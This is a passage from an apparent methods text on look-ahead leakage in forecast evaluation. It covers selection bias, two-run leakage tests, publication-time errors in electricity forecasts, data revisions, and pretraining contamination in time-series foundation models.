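The forecaster still has to choose between subtracting a line, differencing and leaving the series alone. Choosing the one with the lowest test error makes the reported accuracy too high, even if every candidate is free of leakage. In the earlier validation example, where the errors were independent, the lowest score among ten equally good treatments was about 0.31 too low on average. With three treatments, it would be about 0.17 too low. Scores on the same series are usually correlated, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.8 the lowest of ten is still about 0.14 too low. If the true MASE is 1, the error would appear 14 per cent lower by chance.

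The same luck affects a choice made on validation data, but it doesn't carry over to the test period, so the chosen treatment's test score remains a fair estimate. In the example series, the forecaster could run the whole procedure for each candidate treatment from origins 32 to 39, which forecast quarters 33 to 40. They would then pick one, fix every setting, and run it once from origins 40 to 47.

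Each candidate must go through all the steps at every validation origin. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source forecasting app, reports that an earlier version did not repeat three data-dependent steps inside its validation folds. The error did not involve the test data, but validation scores from analyses that used those steps may differ in the corrected version. Such a leak does not inflate the final test score, but it can favour the wrong treatment.

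### A test for leakage

A forecaster can check for leaks by running the program twice. The first run saves every feature, estimate and forecast for one forecast origin. The forecaster then changes every value dated after that origin and reruns the program from the raw data with the same random seed. If any result for that origin differs between the two runs, the program used later data.

If the regression wrongly includes quarter 41, raising that quarter's value from 186 to 286 moves the program's forecast for it from 186 to about 202. With the correct procedure, the forecast stays at 186. If the data are revised, the forecaster should also change every figure published after the origin, including revised figures for earlier dates. Ahmed's software includes an automated test of this kind.

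A small change to the later values can miss a leak. If a program scales the data by the minimum and maximum of the full series, and all later values lie inside the training range, small changes don't affect the scaling, but multiplying the later values by ten exposes the leak. The check should cover features as well as forecasts, because a tree gives the same forecast as long as a leaked feature stays on the same side of every threshold.

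A clean result doesn't prove that the program is free of leaks. In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, Fonseca (2026) tried a two-run test on 33 programs with planted leaks, and it missed 18. Some leaks occurred only at dates between the origins tested. In other cases, the test changed the data too little to cross a threshold, or the program had relabelled a future value with an earlier date. Fonseca designed the programs to defeat such tests, so the result doesn't estimate how often the test fails in ordinary work. Testing every origin, with large changes in both directions, should catch many of these cases.

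Fonseca's alternative is a checker that determines, without running the program, when each input became available. It caught all 33 leaks but rejected 15 of 20 clean programs because it could not determine what their calculations did with the values. Fonseca proved that no checker can certify every program, although a check is possible if the availability dates do not depend on the data values.

The two-run test also needs correct release dates. If the file labels a figure with the month it describes instead of the day it came out, the test treats the figure as available before its release. The test cannot detect revisions in a file that holds only the latest figures, and it does not change what a pretrained model had already learned when the forecaster downloaded it.

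### Publication times and revised data

Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, measured how often the wrong date causes a leak in the British electricity market. Traders rely on forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand when they submit orders to auctions that close at fixed times. Each archived forecast is labelled with the start time of the weather model behind it, but clients typically received the forecast about three to seven hours later.

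Alfalah compared the timestamps of 128,656 forecasts from ten weather-model set-ups with the deadlines of two daily auctions from 2022 to 2026. For six of the set-ups, at one of the two auctions, the latest forecast labelled before the deadline was not yet available at the deadline on more than 99 per cent of days.

One American weather model's forecast came out too late for the day-ahead auction on 0.6 per cent of winter days and 99.8 per cent of summer days. It was released at about 09:33 universal time. The auction closed at 09:50 UK clock time, which is 09:50 universal time in winter but 08:50 in summer. A researcher who checked only winter dates would have found almost no late forecasts.

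The unavailable forecasts appeared anywhere from 9 per cent less accurate to 24 per cent more accurate than forecasts that were final before the deadline. The largest gains were for demand, where the error in the vendor's forecasts followed an unexplained daily cycle. Runs that started at 06:00 had an average error of 751 megawatts, compared with 920 megawatts for those that started at midnight. The mistaken rule happened to select the best run of the day for one auction and a worse one for the other.

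Measured electricity output was also revised. Alfalah downloaded the same history in June and October 2026 and found that the wind output figures for each of the last 32 days before the June download had changed, by a median of 0.9 per cent. Auction prices had not changed. The vendor overwrites old output figures, so a researcher cannot recover what traders saw. Alfalah recommends using output figures only after a safe delay, selecting forecasts that were final before the deadline, and saving every input as it arrives.

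Economic data have the same problem, with longer delays. If the value for quarter 40 comes out during quarter 41, a forecaster at the end of quarter 40 has data only through quarter 39, and a forecast of quarter 41 is two steps ahead. Scoring it as a one-step forecast would make the method look better than it is. Some series entered the ALFRED archive only after many revisions, so, as Ahmed warns, the earliest figure stored there may not be the first one published.

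### Models that have already seen the test period

The procedure controls the data a forecaster supplies, but a pretrained model also uses what it learned from its own training data. If those data run to 2023, a forecast as of 2015 uses eight years of later information.

Training on later data does not always make forecasts look more accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, used five pretrained models, each with yearly editions trained on data up to a known date. They gave every edition the same past returns and forecast stock returns in the United States and 13 other countries up to a year ahead. With models trained on US shares, the edition whose training ended before the forecast origin had lower squared error than the later editions in 18 of 20 US comparisons.

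They also compared two one-year updates. Adding a year of data from before the origin lowered the squared error by 0.72 percentage points, relative to the error of a historical-average forecast. Adding the year that crossed the origin raised the error by 5.65 points. Results were more mixed for models trained on global shares, where the later editions gave a median improvement of 1.37 points in the US comparisons.

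Chen and colleagues conclude that training on later data violates the rules of a historical test whether or not accuracy rises. Their results are a limited guide to growing economic series, because monthly returns have little trend and are hard to predict. The models were also trained on daily returns of individual firms. Each edition was trained separately, so some of the difference between editions may be due to chance.

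Other evidence shows that the effect can be large. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark with three datasets on which some of the tested models had already trained. It reports that these models' squared errors were 47 to 184 per cent lower than those of the best other models. An error cannot be more than 100 per cent lower, so the percentages probably measure how much higher the other models' errors were. In that case, the models that had trained on the data had errors 32 to 65 per cent lower. Some of that gap may come from better models rather than leakage.

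In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in the Chronos models. They compared rain gauges whose records were in the training data with similar gauges whose records were not. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage was below about 5 to 6 per cent of the models' training loss. They also estimate that each day of a record appeared only about once in Chronos's training. When they added exact copies of series to the training data, most of the models they tested began to forecast those copies measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures. Popular economic series appear in many public collections, so a model may have been trained on them more often than on a rain gauge's records.

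Forecasters can avoid the problem by using a version of the model trained only on data from before the forecast origin, if one exists, or by testing only on dates after the model's release. Yang and colleagues found that the second option makes comparisons with older data difficult, because recent rainfall was easier to forecast than older rainfall, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect they wanted to measure.

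Public benchmarks have to rely on what developers disclose. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report, for each of 100 forecasting tasks, whether their model trained on any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, they replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model of its type without overlap when the benchmark came out. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean scoring models on different tasks, and dropping it for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

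The reported overlap was 28 per cent of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 per cent for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2, which ranked first and shares several authors with the benchmark. Moirai-2.0's overall result therefore uses Chronos-Bolt's scores on more than a quarter of the tasks. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap, the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

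The rule has two gaps that matter for economic data. It does not count training on the monthly version of a series as overlap with the quarterly version. It also does not count training on other countries' retail sales through 2021, even though a model trained on them would have learned from the collapse and rebound of 2020. Using forecasts published before the outcome exists avoids both gaps, but a quarterly series has only four outcomes a year.
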